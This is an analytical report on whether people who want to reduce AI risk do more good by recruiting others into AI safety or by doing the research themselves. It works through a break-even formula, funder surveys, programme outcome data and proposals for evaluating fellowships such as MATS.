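# Recruiting AI safety researchers versus doing the research oneself: the multiplier argument

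## What the multiplier argument claims

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risk that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe. It includes technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or working out what happens inside a neural network, and policy work, such as drafting legislation or advising governments. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on these risks grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025.

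According to the multiplier argument, someone who wants to contribute to AI safety does more good by recruiting others than by doing research or policy work themselves, which is called direct work. Ten people produce more than one person doing similar work, however hard-working, so someone who brings ten people into the field may contribute more than a researcher could alone. Many people who run or fund recruiting programmes believe this, and some of them think a fair number of today's researchers should be recruiting instead.

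### What recruiting consists of

Recruiting means any effort to bring people into AI safety work, from a conversation with a friend to a funded training programme. It is part of field-building, which also includes things like shared offices and conferences for people already in the field. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, prefers the term "capacity-building".

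*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026), by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes how the researcher Adam Kaufman encountered several kinds of recruiting in a row. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the student AI safety club, and at one of the club's retreats he talked with Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, a research fellowship, spent it at Redwood, took time off from his degree and stayed on as an employee.

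University groups like Harvard's are often the first step. Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024 that gives such groups money and mentors, reports that it now supports over 100 student organisers a semester, up from 15. Courses reach more people in less depth. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and teaches free online courses to cohorts of students. According to its *About us* page, it has trained over 10,000 people and has a staff of 20.

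Fellowships are smaller and far more expensive. MATS runs for twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, and pairs each fellow with a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or a research group such as Redwood. It offers fellows in its early 2027 cohort housing, meals, travel and a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on the technical tracks. Since late 2021, MATS has supported over 500 researchers with more than 100 mentors.

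People also enter the field through events, from large conferences to the residential workshops for about 30 people that Kairos runs, and through media such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, the scenario *AI 2027* and YouTube channels. Bergal warns that most people who make such content should expect a small audience, because a handful of works get nearly all the attention. In her experience, programmes and events can change careers without being exceptionally good.

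Recruiting includes both persuasion and training. A first-year student who gets a copy of *The Precipice* from a friend may never have thought about AI safety, whereas a MATS applicant has usually already decided to work on it and wants skills and contacts. The multiplier argument usually describes persuasion, but much of the money goes to training, where it is harder to think of the recruiter's contribution as "one more person".

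### Counterfactual and marginal

Kaufman told Bergal that the Harvard club was "probably fairly counterfactual for me". In this field, an influence is called counterfactual if it changed the outcome. A club's counterfactual effect on a student is the difference between the student's life with the club and what it would have been without it. A student who would have become a safety researcher anyway adds nothing to the club's counterfactual effect, even if he attended every meeting.

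Recruitment programmes often just bring people into the field sooner. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. The credit due to those programmes is for the time he gained, not his whole career.

Several people can also claim full credit for the same career. Kaufman thinks the club, the conversation in the hot tub and the internship at Redwood each probably made the difference. If he is right, the people behind each of them could truthfully say that he would not be where he is without them, and adding up their claims would count his career three times.

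Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* defines the other term, "marginal" impact, as what a contribution adds to the impact already there, as distinct from the average impact of all contributions so far. The two usually differ because the best opportunities tend to be taken first. For example, a university's first AI safety club may find a dozen students who were waiting for one, while a second club would mostly find the same students. The average over both clubs would still look good, which would mislead anyone deciding whether to start the second.

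### Two versions of the argument

80,000 Hours gives the simplest version in an article on promoting effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and reason how to help others most. 80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism* asks the reader to compare two options:

1. Pledge 10% of your income to effective charities.
2. Pledge 10% of your income to effective charities, and persuade a friend to do the same.

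The second does "probably about twice as much" good. The founders of Giving What We Can, a community of people who take this pledge, reasoned the same way in 2009. 80,000 Hours reports that by 2014, members had given more than $6 to effective charities for every $1 Giving What We Can had spent on building its membership. The article concludes that whatever the best actions are, it is always more effective still to mobilise more people to take them, if you can.

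The arithmetic is hard to fault, but the example is unusually easy because the second option includes all of the first. The persuader still gives 10%. Persuading takes time but displaces no donations, so nobody has to ask whether it was worth what it displaced. With research, the contribution is itself time, so an afternoon spent on a friend's career plans can't be spent on an experiment.

Bergal applies the argument to AI safety in what she calls its naive form. You can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of their life. Recruiting the friend is most likely the better use of your time, because it multiplies your lifetime impact "by almost a factor of 2".

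The total is "almost" double because persuading the friend takes time. If a career lasts 40 years and the persuading takes a month, the recruiter works 39 years and 11 months and the friend works 40. The gain shrinks as the persuading takes longer, and a researcher who spends an entire career recruiting one equally talented person adds nothing to the field's total output. Someone who recruits for a whole career has to bring in two such people to double what the recruiter would have produced as a researcher, unless the recruits also recruit others, as Matt Wage argued in 2012 that they could.

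MATS began as a side project of full-time Stanford students, and Bergal reports that much successful recruiting started as, or still is, something people do alongside their main job. But her post mostly urges people to recruit full time, and the example with the friend applies less well to that choice.

### What has to be true

Bergal says the argument depends on a few premises, and she names two: how good the forgone direct work would have been, and how tractable it is to convince people as talented as oneself. Most of her post is about tractability. She cites testimonials and Coefficient Giving's surveys, in which most respondents credited a programme it funds with shaping their path, to answer the worry that career choices are too chaotic for anyone to steer. She says she has no rigorous method of comparison for the forgone work and is offering intuitions.

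The value of the research a recruiter gives up varies enormously from person to person. If that research would have gone nowhere, almost any successful recruiting is worth more. But doing research can also bring people into the field. An academic may train dozens of students while doing research, as 80,000 Hours points out, and good papers persuade outsiders that there is something to work on in AI safety. A researcher who leaves to recruit full-time gives up any recruits their research would have attracted.

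Tractability combines three premises. Persuasion must succeed often enough to justify the time it takes. The friend must not have been about to enter the field anyway. The friend must also be as good as the recruiter, which is reasonable to assume of one's own friends but much less so of the thousands who apply to an online course. 80,000 Hours holds that the best people in the field are considerably more productive than their peers. If so, recruiting one of them is a very good result, but a top researcher who gives up a whole research career to recruit needs more than one ordinary recruit to make up for it.

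Bergal's wording implies further premises that she does not list. "For the rest of their life" means that the friend starts soon and stays. Starting soon matters a great deal to anyone who expects the decisive period for AI to come within a few years. The friend must also work on making AI safer, and some people who enter the field through safety programmes take jobs building more capable systems instead.

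The multiplier argument also depends on what the recruit was doing before. In the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader asked why someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety at all, and reported meeting dozens of people who felt pressured to do so regardless of their skills. Another replied with the example of two doctors who had left strong careers in public health and now do exceptional work on AI risk. Both can be right about the people they know. The world gains only the difference in value between a recruit's new work and their old work. The argument is therefore strongest for someone whose old work did little good, and weaker for a good doctor, unless one thinks, as most people who make the argument seem to, that AI risk is so much more pressing than medicine that the loss is negligible.

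### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People draw at least three conclusions from the multiplier argument. The mildest is that some recruiting is worthwhile, in the sense that the field is better off with MATS or the Harvard club than without them. A stronger conclusion is that a particular person should recruit instead of doing research. The strongest is that the field as a whole should move people from research into recruiting. Nearly all the evidence that recruiting works supports only the mildest conclusion.

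80,000 Hours applies the multiplier argument to BlueDot Impact. According to its guide, over 7,000 people have taken part in BlueDot's programmes, and almost 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. Even if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, that would equal nearly 100 careers. BlueDot had seven staff at the time of writing, so 80,000 Hours infers that each of them has probably contributed more than they would have in a role without the multiplier.

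The 10% is an assumption rather than a measurement, but if it is right, BlueDot has brought in about 14 careers per member of staff, not counting the outside facilitators who taught many of the classes. That would be excellent evidence that BlueDot was worth running, and decent evidence that its staff together chose well. However, this is an average over the organisation's whole history, and somebody deciding today whether to leave research needs to know what one more person would add. BlueDot now has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year, and the calculation doesn't show how many careers, if any, the fiftieth will bring in.

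For someone choosing between recruiting and research, their own skills matter at least as much as the average result. Suppose that running a student group for a year brings one additional person into the field. Someone who is very good at hosting events but writes mediocre papers should probably run the group, while a gifted researcher who dislikes social events probably should not, even though the evidence about the group is the same for both. Bergal would probably agree, since she encourages people to think about career choices individually. She describes those best suited to the work as entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject.

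Good individual decisions don't settle the right balance of researchers and recruiters for the field. If a gifted recruiter is doing research and a gifted researcher is running a fellowship, they should switch jobs, but the switch leaves the number of people in each role unchanged. Showing that the balance is wrong requires comparing what one more recruiter would add with what one more researcher would add. The two are not independent, because a fellowship like MATS needs experienced researchers as mentors.

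Bergal claims that many marginal hires at research and policy organisations would do more good building recruiting organisations, but her surveys and testimonials are not enough to establish this. Evidence about hiring supports it better. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, a think tank, drew thousands of applications, while the job of helping to run that fellowship attracted only a few qualified candidates. This suggests that people qualified to do recruiting work are scarce, but it doesn't show how much filling such a post is worth compared with adding another researcher.

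### Who makes the argument

Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. The team has 11 staff, about a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. It has funded MATS, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours, among other projects. So when she argues that recruiting is underrated, she is arguing for the importance of her own team's work. Her history counts somewhat in her favour, because she came to this view before she worked on capacity-building full-time. She joined in 2021, split her time between technical safety grants and capacity-building, and then moved entirely to capacity-building because she judged it several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She adds that opportunities in technical research look significantly better now than they did then.

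In its article on effective altruism, 80,000 Hours tells readers to take the case "with a grain of salt" because it belongs to the movement it is recommending, and discloses that it has received money from the fund to which it directs donors. The newer guide to AI safety field-building should not count as independent support for Bergal's argument, because it cites her post and Coefficient Giving's survey, and she commented on a draft. Kairos, which makes a similar case, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, and credits Bergal and her team with substantially shaping its plans.

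None of this makes them wrong, and the people who run these programmes know them far better than anyone else does. Their stake matters most in the comparison with research, where the evidence runs out and conclusions depend on judgement.

Bergal also asked Ryan Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who run the research organisation Redwood. Greenblatt, its chief scientist, agreed that the work is underrated, but emphasised that researchers should spend more of their time recruiting while remaining researchers. Shlegeris encourages his staff to do this. He said he did not know how many of the people Bergal has in mind could found or help to lead a recruiting organisation, but that those who can should strongly consider it. Both men also have a stake in these programmes, since Redwood hires from them and Kaufman was one such hire. Shlegeris thought it very unclear whether MATS or Redwood was the better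 way to get more technical safety research done, and called MATS "at the very least competitive".

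## The break-even calculation

In December 2024, Ben Millwood was choosing between a job in AI safety and a job at 80,000 Hours. He had heard about the safety job through 80,000 Hours, so he wondered whether he would do more for AI safety by working at 80,000 Hours and making sure that two more people heard about such jobs. He asked this on 4 December in *Ben Millwood's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism. He found the argument "naive and implausible" in that form, but he didn't know what the sophisticated version would be.

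Part of what bothered him was the resemblance to a pyramid scheme. People who join one also think they can surely find two recruits, who can surely find more, but because the population is finite, most members will recruit nobody. Millwood noted that this only shows that not everyone can be a recruiter, and doesn't show when to stop. His own rule was to stop when recruiting becomes less useful than the alternative, which may happen long before it becomes useless.

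Millwood also considered companies that want to spend years hiring before they sell anything. Such a company needs a loan, and lenders mostly refuse. He suspected that the lenders are right, because many optimistic projections of what hiring will bring are wrong. He didn't know how far this applies to charities. A lender who keeps making bad loans runs out of money, but no similar check automatically stops a grantmaker who overrates recruiting.

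### The hidden costs

Later the same day Millwood tried to work out why two recruits for the price of one researcher seemed too good. He suspected that there wouldn't really be two additional people, or that getting them would cost more than it appeared to, and he listed the reasons he could think of:

- The recruits may be worse at the job than the recruiter would have been.
- Organisations may have enough good candidates already, and lack the managers to take them on or the money to pay them.
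- A new employee at first uses up more of their colleagues' time than they give back. Millwood recalled a former employer putting this period at somewhere between 6 and 18 months, though he could imagine jobs where it ends on the second day. Recruiting incurs the delay twice, once for the recruiter and once for the recruits.
- A recruiter can easily take credit for someone who would have got the job anyway, or fail to notice that the person's new job is no better than the one they would otherwise have had.

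Alex Lawsen, replying to Millwood the next day, thought that the last item was most of the answer. For a recruit to be fully counterfactual, their career would have to have been worth about nothing without the recruiter, and they would now have to do the job the recruiter gave up for at least as long as the recruiter would have. Lawsen called this a really high bar. Anyone who expected to find two such people, as skilled as themselves, should in his view go ahead and recruit. But most people who take a valuable job after talking to a recruiter had a fair chance of hearing about it anyway, and a fair chance of finding some other valuable job if they hadn't. (He found it easier to think of recruiters as bringing people's entry forward.)

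Nix Goldowsky-Dill suggested a crude model with two inputs: how many counterfactual researchers a recruiter produces each year, and how quickly an additional researcher loses value by arriving later. Plugging in numbers made the recruiting job look better, which didn't match Goldowsky-Dill's gut feeling.

### The formula

A slightly longer formula covers most of Millwood's list:

**M = n × q × c × T × d**

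The multiplier, M, is the number of years of the recruiter's own direct work, if done today, that would equal the value of the direct work produced by one year of recruiting. The recruiter gives up one year of direct work, so recruiting breaks even when M is 1.

| | Meaning | Naive | Base case | Kinder inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | Recruits per year of recruiting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q | Relative quality: a recruit's yearly output divided by what the recruiter would have produced | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
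| c | Counterfactual share: the part of a recruit's work that would not have happened without the recruiter | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| T | Years each recruit works | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| d | Average discount for lateness | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **M** | **Multiplier** | **10** | **0.9** | **2.9** |

The formula is a simplification made for this report. Nobody in the thread proposed it, and the numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the calculation. Published models that count quality-adjusted research years multiply similar quantities in much more detail.

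Because n is a yearly rate, M depends on how long the recruiter takes to find Millwood's two additional people. Suppose both are as good as the recruiter and fully counterfactual, and each works for ten years with the discount in the table. M is 12 if the recruiter finds them in one year, but if it takes ten years, n is 0.2 and M is 1.2, barely better than staying in research. So even Lawsen's demanding condition isn't quite enough on its own.

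Weaker recruits lower q, undeserved credit lowers c, and onboarding lowers d. A shortage of managers or money has no variable of its own, but it mainly lowers c. If an organisation can take on only one more person, hiring a recruit displaces somebody else, and the field gains only the difference between their contributions. The shortage of managers is probably real. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety as having many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, so experienced staff sometimes have to manage when they would be more useful doing something else.

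### The base case

A researcher spends a year recruiting instead of doing research. One person goes into AI safety after meeting her, and he will work in the field for ten years. On the naive view, she has exchanged one year of work for ten.

He produces half as much each year as she would have, so his ten years are worth five of hers. Only 30% of that work depends on her, which reduces the total to 1.5 of her years. Lawsen's two reasons are enough to make the counterfactual share, c, as low as 0.3. If the recruit had an even chance of entering the field without her and, if he didn't enter it, a 40% chance of doing something equally valuable elsewhere, c is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

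The last step discounts the recruit's work because it comes later. At a rate of 8%, each year of delay divides the value of a year's work by 1.08. The recruit starts two years after she meets him, so his first year of work is worth about 0.82 of a year done today, and his tenth about 0.41. The average over the ten years is 0.6, and 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. The field therefore gained the equivalent of a little under eleven months of research for the year she gave up.

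None of the three discounts would have done this alone. M would be 5 with only the discount for quality, 3 with only the counterfactual share, and 6 with only the discount for lateness. Because the discounts multiply, someone who considers the objections one at a time can answer each correctly ("yes, but even so it's worth it") and still reach the wrong conclusion. Three discounts that each leave slightly less than half of the value are enough to cancel a tenfold advantage.

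This probably explains much of the gap between the argument and Millwood's intuition. The multiplier is easy to see because it is a single large number, while the factors that offset it are several moderate numbers that people wouldn't normally think to multiply together.

### Kinder inputs

The same arithmetic can also favour recruiting. If the recruit is 80% as productive as she is, and 60% of his work depends on her, M rises to about 2.9, so a year of recruiting is worth nearly three years of research. Neither assumption is extreme. The first multiplies M by 1.6 and the second by 2, so together they more than triple it.

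So the base case being just below break-even is not significant. Raising the counterfactual share from 0.3 to a third would bring M to exactly 1, and nobody can measure that share so precisely. Two people who differ only slightly on each input can reach opposite conclusions about whether to recruit.

Matt Putz did a version of this calculation for effective altruism in general, assuming a 40-year career. On the most naive estimate, he wrote, a year of full-time recruiting breaks even if it has a 1 in 40 chance of attracting one person as good as the recruiter. He thought the true figure might be more like 1 in 10, which he still considered very doable. He invited others to argue against this and withheld his own objections.

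His guess of 1 in 10 is close to what the formula gives. Forty years of work, starting after two years and discounted at 8%, are worth about 10.6 years done today, because the later decades count for little. The break-even chance is then about 1 in 11. With the ten-year career of the base case, the recruit's work is worth six years done today, and the break-even chance is 1 in 6. Quadrupling the length of the career less than doubles its value, so anyone who changes T has to recalculate d as well. The recruiter in the base case gains the equivalent of 0.15 of a person like herself each year, after allowing for quality and for what would have happened anyway. That is enough to meet Putz's threshold but not quite enough to meet the stricter one of 1 in 6.

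A recruiter can also do well with a very low counterfactual share if n is large, as in 80,000 Hours' estimate for BlueDot Impact. If BlueDot had employed seven people for all five years since 2021, its nearly 1,000 alumni in the field would come to about 29 recruits per year of staff time. With c at 0.1 and the other inputs as in the base case, M is between 8 and 9.

This is still an average that depends on an assumed 10%, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some alumni will leave the field and others have yet to enter it. But M would have to fall by a factor of more than eight to reach break-even, so the case for BlueDot would still hold if the estimates were off by a fair amount, while the case for the lone recruiter would not.

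### What the formula leaves out

The formula multiplies averages, which is accurate only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose a recruiter brings in two kinds of people in equal numbers. The strong ones have a relative quality of 0.9 but would nearly all have come anyway, so their counterfactual share is 0.1. The weak ones have a quality of 0.1 and a counterfactual share of 0.5. The averages are 0.5 and 0.3, as in the base case, but the true multiplier is 0.42, so this recruiter should go back to research. If the two shares are swapped, so that the strong recruits are the ones who needed persuading, the averages stay the same but the multiplier is 1.38, and the recruiter should keep recruiting.

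It isn't obvious which of these is closer to the truth. Talented people who care about AI risk may well find the field by themselves. But, as 80,000 Hours points out, the most capable people tend to have good alternatives, so they may be the most likely to end up elsewhere if nobody makes the case to them.

The same average can also come from very uneven results. A relative quality of 0.5 could mean that every recruit is half as productive as the recruiter, or that one in twenty is ten times as productive and the rest contribute nothing. In the second case, if each recruiter spends a year bringing in one person, nineteen out of twenty recruiters get a multiplier of zero and the twentieth gets 18. M is still 0.9 on average, but no recruiter gets a result close to that, and a recruiter would learn very little about her own value from a few years of results.

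The formula also counts only the first generation of recruits. If a recruit brings in others, M is too low, possibly by a lot. This feature of the argument reminded Millwood of pyramid schemes, and it needs a separate calculation.

The calculation also leaves out harm, unless harmful recruits count as negative in the average quality. If one recruit in ten did as much damage as an ordinary recruit does good, the average would fall by a fifth, and the base case from 0.9 to 0.72. Even then, the average would miss anyone who would have joined but was put off by a clumsy recruiter, because that person never appears among the recruits. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage. It thinks that people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that those who never get involved are hard to survey.

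Finally, the formula counts only the recruiter's time. Suppose the recruit needs a day a week from a mentor for his first year, which is a fifth of a working year. If the mentor is as productive as the recruiter, and 70% of the mentoring would have happened anyway, the extra mentoring takes the equivalent of 0.06 of a year of the recruiter's time, which hardly matters. But good mentors are often among the best researchers in the field. If this one is five times as productive as the recruiter, the loss is 0.3 of a year, and the multiplier in the base case falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

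## How many additional people recruiting brings in

In the break-even formula, n and c determine how many people the field gains from a year of recruiting. A recruiter can usually count n, the people who enter after meeting her, but she can't observe c, because it depends on what those people would have done if she had stayed in research. Nearly all the published evidence on c is people's own accounts of their careers.

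### The funder's surveys

Coefficient Giving has twice surveyed a few hundred people about how they came to do their work. It ran the first survey between September and November 2020, when it was called Open Philanthropy. Its staff asked well-connected people in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend others whose careers looked especially valuable. One guideline was that the recommender should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see the person barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered them $200 each, and got 217 responses to a questionnaire that took about three hours.

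The respondents listed everything since their teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of people with a similar start in life, such as siblings or classmates, and then picked the four most important items. Open Philanthropy received 867 answers, which ranged from the very general to the very specific, such as "my mom". Although the instructions encouraged respondents to look beyond effective altruism, 45–50% of the answers concerned it or communities close to it.

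The group in Eli Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) included people in biosecurity and movement-building as well as AI safety. Rose could not tell what kind of work a large share of them would end up doing, partly because they were young.

In 2023 the funder ran a similar survey with 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, and people early in their careers who looked promising. They too named, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their current path. According to Bergal, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and the effective altruism conferences with 12%. Eleven percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that AI could be catastrophic.

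Only six survey respondents named MATS, and five named BlueDot's online AI safety course. The answers mostly reflect the period from 2020 to 2022, when both programmes were small. A prospective recruiter can therefore learn a fair amount from them about the student groups of those years, but very little about the programmes that have grown most since.

### Three careers

Bergal couldn't publish the written answers to the survey, so she asked some people she considers impactful to describe their paths for her post. She admits she cherry-picked them to some extent, but their stories still show how much people differ in what they mean when they credit a programme.

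Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance when he was a student at Cambridge. A call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he could look into AI safety before he was sure he wanted to do it for life, and put him in touch with people in the field (some of whom he already knew but had never approached). After graduating, he nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, but did a year of safety internships instead. If he would not have entered the field without the call, c was close to 1 for him. But he also credits a Harry Potter fan novel he read at 14, a summer programme, the Cambridge effective altruism group and the internships.

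Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which he founded to test AI models for signs of deception. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". However, he had been preparing for AI safety work since university, where someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week, and he was already doing safety research on a grant before he joined MATS. On his account MATS deserves credit for an organisation, but not for a researcher whom the field would otherwise have lost. (The same claim appears in the 2024 alumni report from MATS and in a recruitment post by MATS. It remains one man's judgement, however often one comes across it.)

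Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, says friends at Oxford sped up her entry into the field by "like six months or something". Her career, like Hazell's, would count as a success in a survey of influences, even though the field gained only the extra months of her work.

### Who is missing from the surveys

Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories". The funder looked for people with promising careers and asked them what had helped, so the survey included hardly anyone who joined a student group, lost interest and went into an unrelated career. If ten respondents name a group, it matters a great deal whether the group had thirty members or a thousand, and how many years of organisers' time it used, but the answers don't include this information.

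There is also no comparison group. If nearly every student interested in AI risk joined a student group, many researchers would credit their group with getting them started even if the groups had no effect. They might well be sincere but mistaken, since an eighteen-year-old who looks for a reading group about AI risk is already unusual and might have entered the field anyway.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, was also asking about its own grants. Some of the advisers who chose the respondents in 2020 worked at organisations listed in the questionnaire, and the funder could see who had given each answer. This seems to have affected the results. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents picked their main influences from a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to name the influences themselves. Rose recommends mostly ignoring its ranking from the list, partly because respondents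 may have been thanking it for money it gave to others. In 2023 the team found some respondents through recruiting organisations, and Bergal warns that the funder's name may have primed them. She says the team tries to correct for such effects when it uses the data.

I would be a mistake to throw the surveys out.

Respondents could name anything in their lives, such as a parent or a book, and 60% named a programme that one funder supports. This makes it hard to believe that recruiting has no effect on careers. But the answers don't help much to distinguish a counterfactual share of 0.1 from one of 0.6, which matters because the base case breaks even at about a third.

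In the 2020 results, university groups accounted for 65–75% of the impact that respondents attributed to groups of any kind, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40–55%. A recruiter who starts a group at an ordinary university is therefore unlikely to achieve as much as Harvard's group did. Rose is more hopeful about this gap and suggests that places like Princeton and MIT may have had room for much more impact.

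### What the programmes publish

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters checked what 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA (a technical bootcamp) and Kairos, publish about their results. She is a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of them. None had published results for a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their figures, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

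LASR Labs, a London research programme, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, gives a figure of 70% (58 out of 83) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters could not find a definition of these roles or the number of graduates. 80,000 Hours' figures for BlueDot imply that about 14% of the people BlueDot reached now work full time in the field. Both percentages could be right, since graduates and people reached may be different groups, but readers can't check this.

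MATS, which publishes more outcome data than most programmes, reports that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Its analysis of its own selection process also includes results from a third-quarter 2025 survey of alumni. MATS advises treating these results as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni were more likely to reply. The analysis also needs some care because its summary gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more, while the accompanying table shows between 83% and 100% in every cohort.

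Estimating c from a placement rate requires some idea of what the same people would have done otherwise. MATS asked the scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done that winter instead. In response, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% the same with a mentor, 21% a technology job unrelated to alignment and 13% taking classes. They could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% mentioned independent alignment research of either kind. For these scholars, MATS probably did more to improve their research than to bring them into the field. The question covered only one winter, though, and someone who took classes that winter might have entered the field in the spring.

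Thomas-Walters was most struck by another of MATS's findings, that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as its effect. Her argument seems right about motivation, but a motivated person still needs a mentor, and willingness to work unpaid doesn't show that one was available elsewhere.

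Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He also pointed to MATS's 2024 alumni survey, in which 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" can mean anything from a slim chance to a substantial one, and the figure doesn't show how many respondents would have entered the field anyway. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. Those investigations may well contain better evidence than anything above, but they have never been made public, so outsiders can't assess them.

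### The study nobody has run

Oversubscribed programmes could learn more about their effect by tracking the applicants they reject. Thomas-Walters proposes using regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. If the two groups are about equally good, a later difference in how many work in AI safety is probably due to the programme. She would check where they work eighteen months after the decision, mostly from public sources such as LinkedIn, so the study wouldn't depend on rejected applicants answering a survey.

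The method works only if selection is fairly noisy near the cut-off, which it probably is. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The changes between the first rating and a later one had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who did best had started out as "below average". MATS also has plenty of near misses. For its summer 2026 cohort, it received about 2,200 applications, took roughly 600 applicants to the last stage and made about 120 offers.

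One problem is that rejected applicants can apply again. MATS reports in *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* that 569 of its summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied before. Some people just below the cut-off will get in the following year or go through a rival programme. A study would therefore measure the effect of getting into MATS now rather than later or elsewhere. That is roughly the right measure for deciding whether MATS should add ten places, but it would understate what the field would lose if all such programmes closed.

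In the comments on Thomas-Walters's post, someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, explained that a cohort of 15 is really for the best three, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. A comparison of applicants around the cut-off never includes those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have found a job in the field without help, so the programme may make the biggest difference to those near the cut-off. Neither of them has data, and the disagreement matters because M depends on whether the good recruits are also the ones who wouldn't have entered the field otherwise.

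Some readers wanted to go further and admit people by lottery. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and won't work with weaker ones, and that every cohort matters because very capable AI may be a few years away. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her design uses existing application scores, so it needs no lottery and wouldn't change any cohort. The cohorts are small, so several programmes would probably have to pool their data. ML4Good, which published its own impact assessment in response to her post, says it will aim to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

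### Never coming and coming later

Until somebody runs such a study, a recruiter has to guess c. In the base case, c is 0.3. One way to read this is that the recruit had a 30% chance of never entering the field without the recruiter, and a 70% chance of entering at the same time and doing the same work anyway. On this reading, M is 0.9, as before.

Suppose instead that he would certainly have entered the field without her, but three years later, and that his work ends on the same date either way, perhaps because AI systems will be doing the research by then. He works for ten years instead of seven, so she has again added 30% of his working time. But she added the first three years, which the discount reduces least. They are worth about 0.82, 0.76 and 0.71 of a year done today, or 2.3 years in total. If he is half as productive as she is, M is about 1.15.

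With the same 30%, she is slightly below break-even in one case and slightly above it in the other. The second result depends heavily on the fixed end date. If he would work for ten years whenever he started, she has made his career start earlier without lengthening it, and M is only about 0.62.

Three years is also a large speed-up. With the fixed end date, she needs to bring him forward by about two years and seven months to break even. Brewer's six months would give an M of about 0.2. In the 2024 alumni survey that Kidd quoted, 10% of respondents said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. Those figures are about publication, not entry into the field, but they give little reason to think speed-ups of several years are common.

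Without recruitment, most recruits would probably have had some chance of never entering the field and some chance of entering later. For someone with a 10% chance of never entering and a 90% chance of entering a year later, M is about 0.67, again assuming the fixed end date. A recruiter who hears "I'd probably have got here eventually" should ask when, because recruiting that person could have added anything from a few weeks to most of a career.

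### Whether the field has room

Even a recruit who would certainly have become a lawyer otherwise adds little if he takes a job that someone equally good would have filled. Thomas-Walters therefore asks both whether the person would have got there anyway and whether someone as good would have filled the role. None of the 17 programmes she examined had published anything on the second question. The closest she found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired a candidate it hadn't otherwise been considering.

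In the base case, suppose the job would otherwise have gone to someone 80% as productive as the recruit. If that person leaves the field, the field gains only a fifth of the recruit's output, and M falls from 0.9 to 0.18. If they get another safety job instead, they may displace someone else, who may displace another person in turn. The field's gain is the difference in productivity between the recruit and whoever is left without a safety job at the end of the chain. That difference is large for an outstanding recruit and small for an average one.

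Junior researchers now appear to be plentiful. MATS reported in 2025 that applications to its programme were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of working researchers in the field was growing by a factor of 1.25. If both rates continued, applications per working researcher would double in two years. However, applications are a poor measure of new people, since about a quarter of MATS's latest applicants had applied before and many people apply to several programmes.

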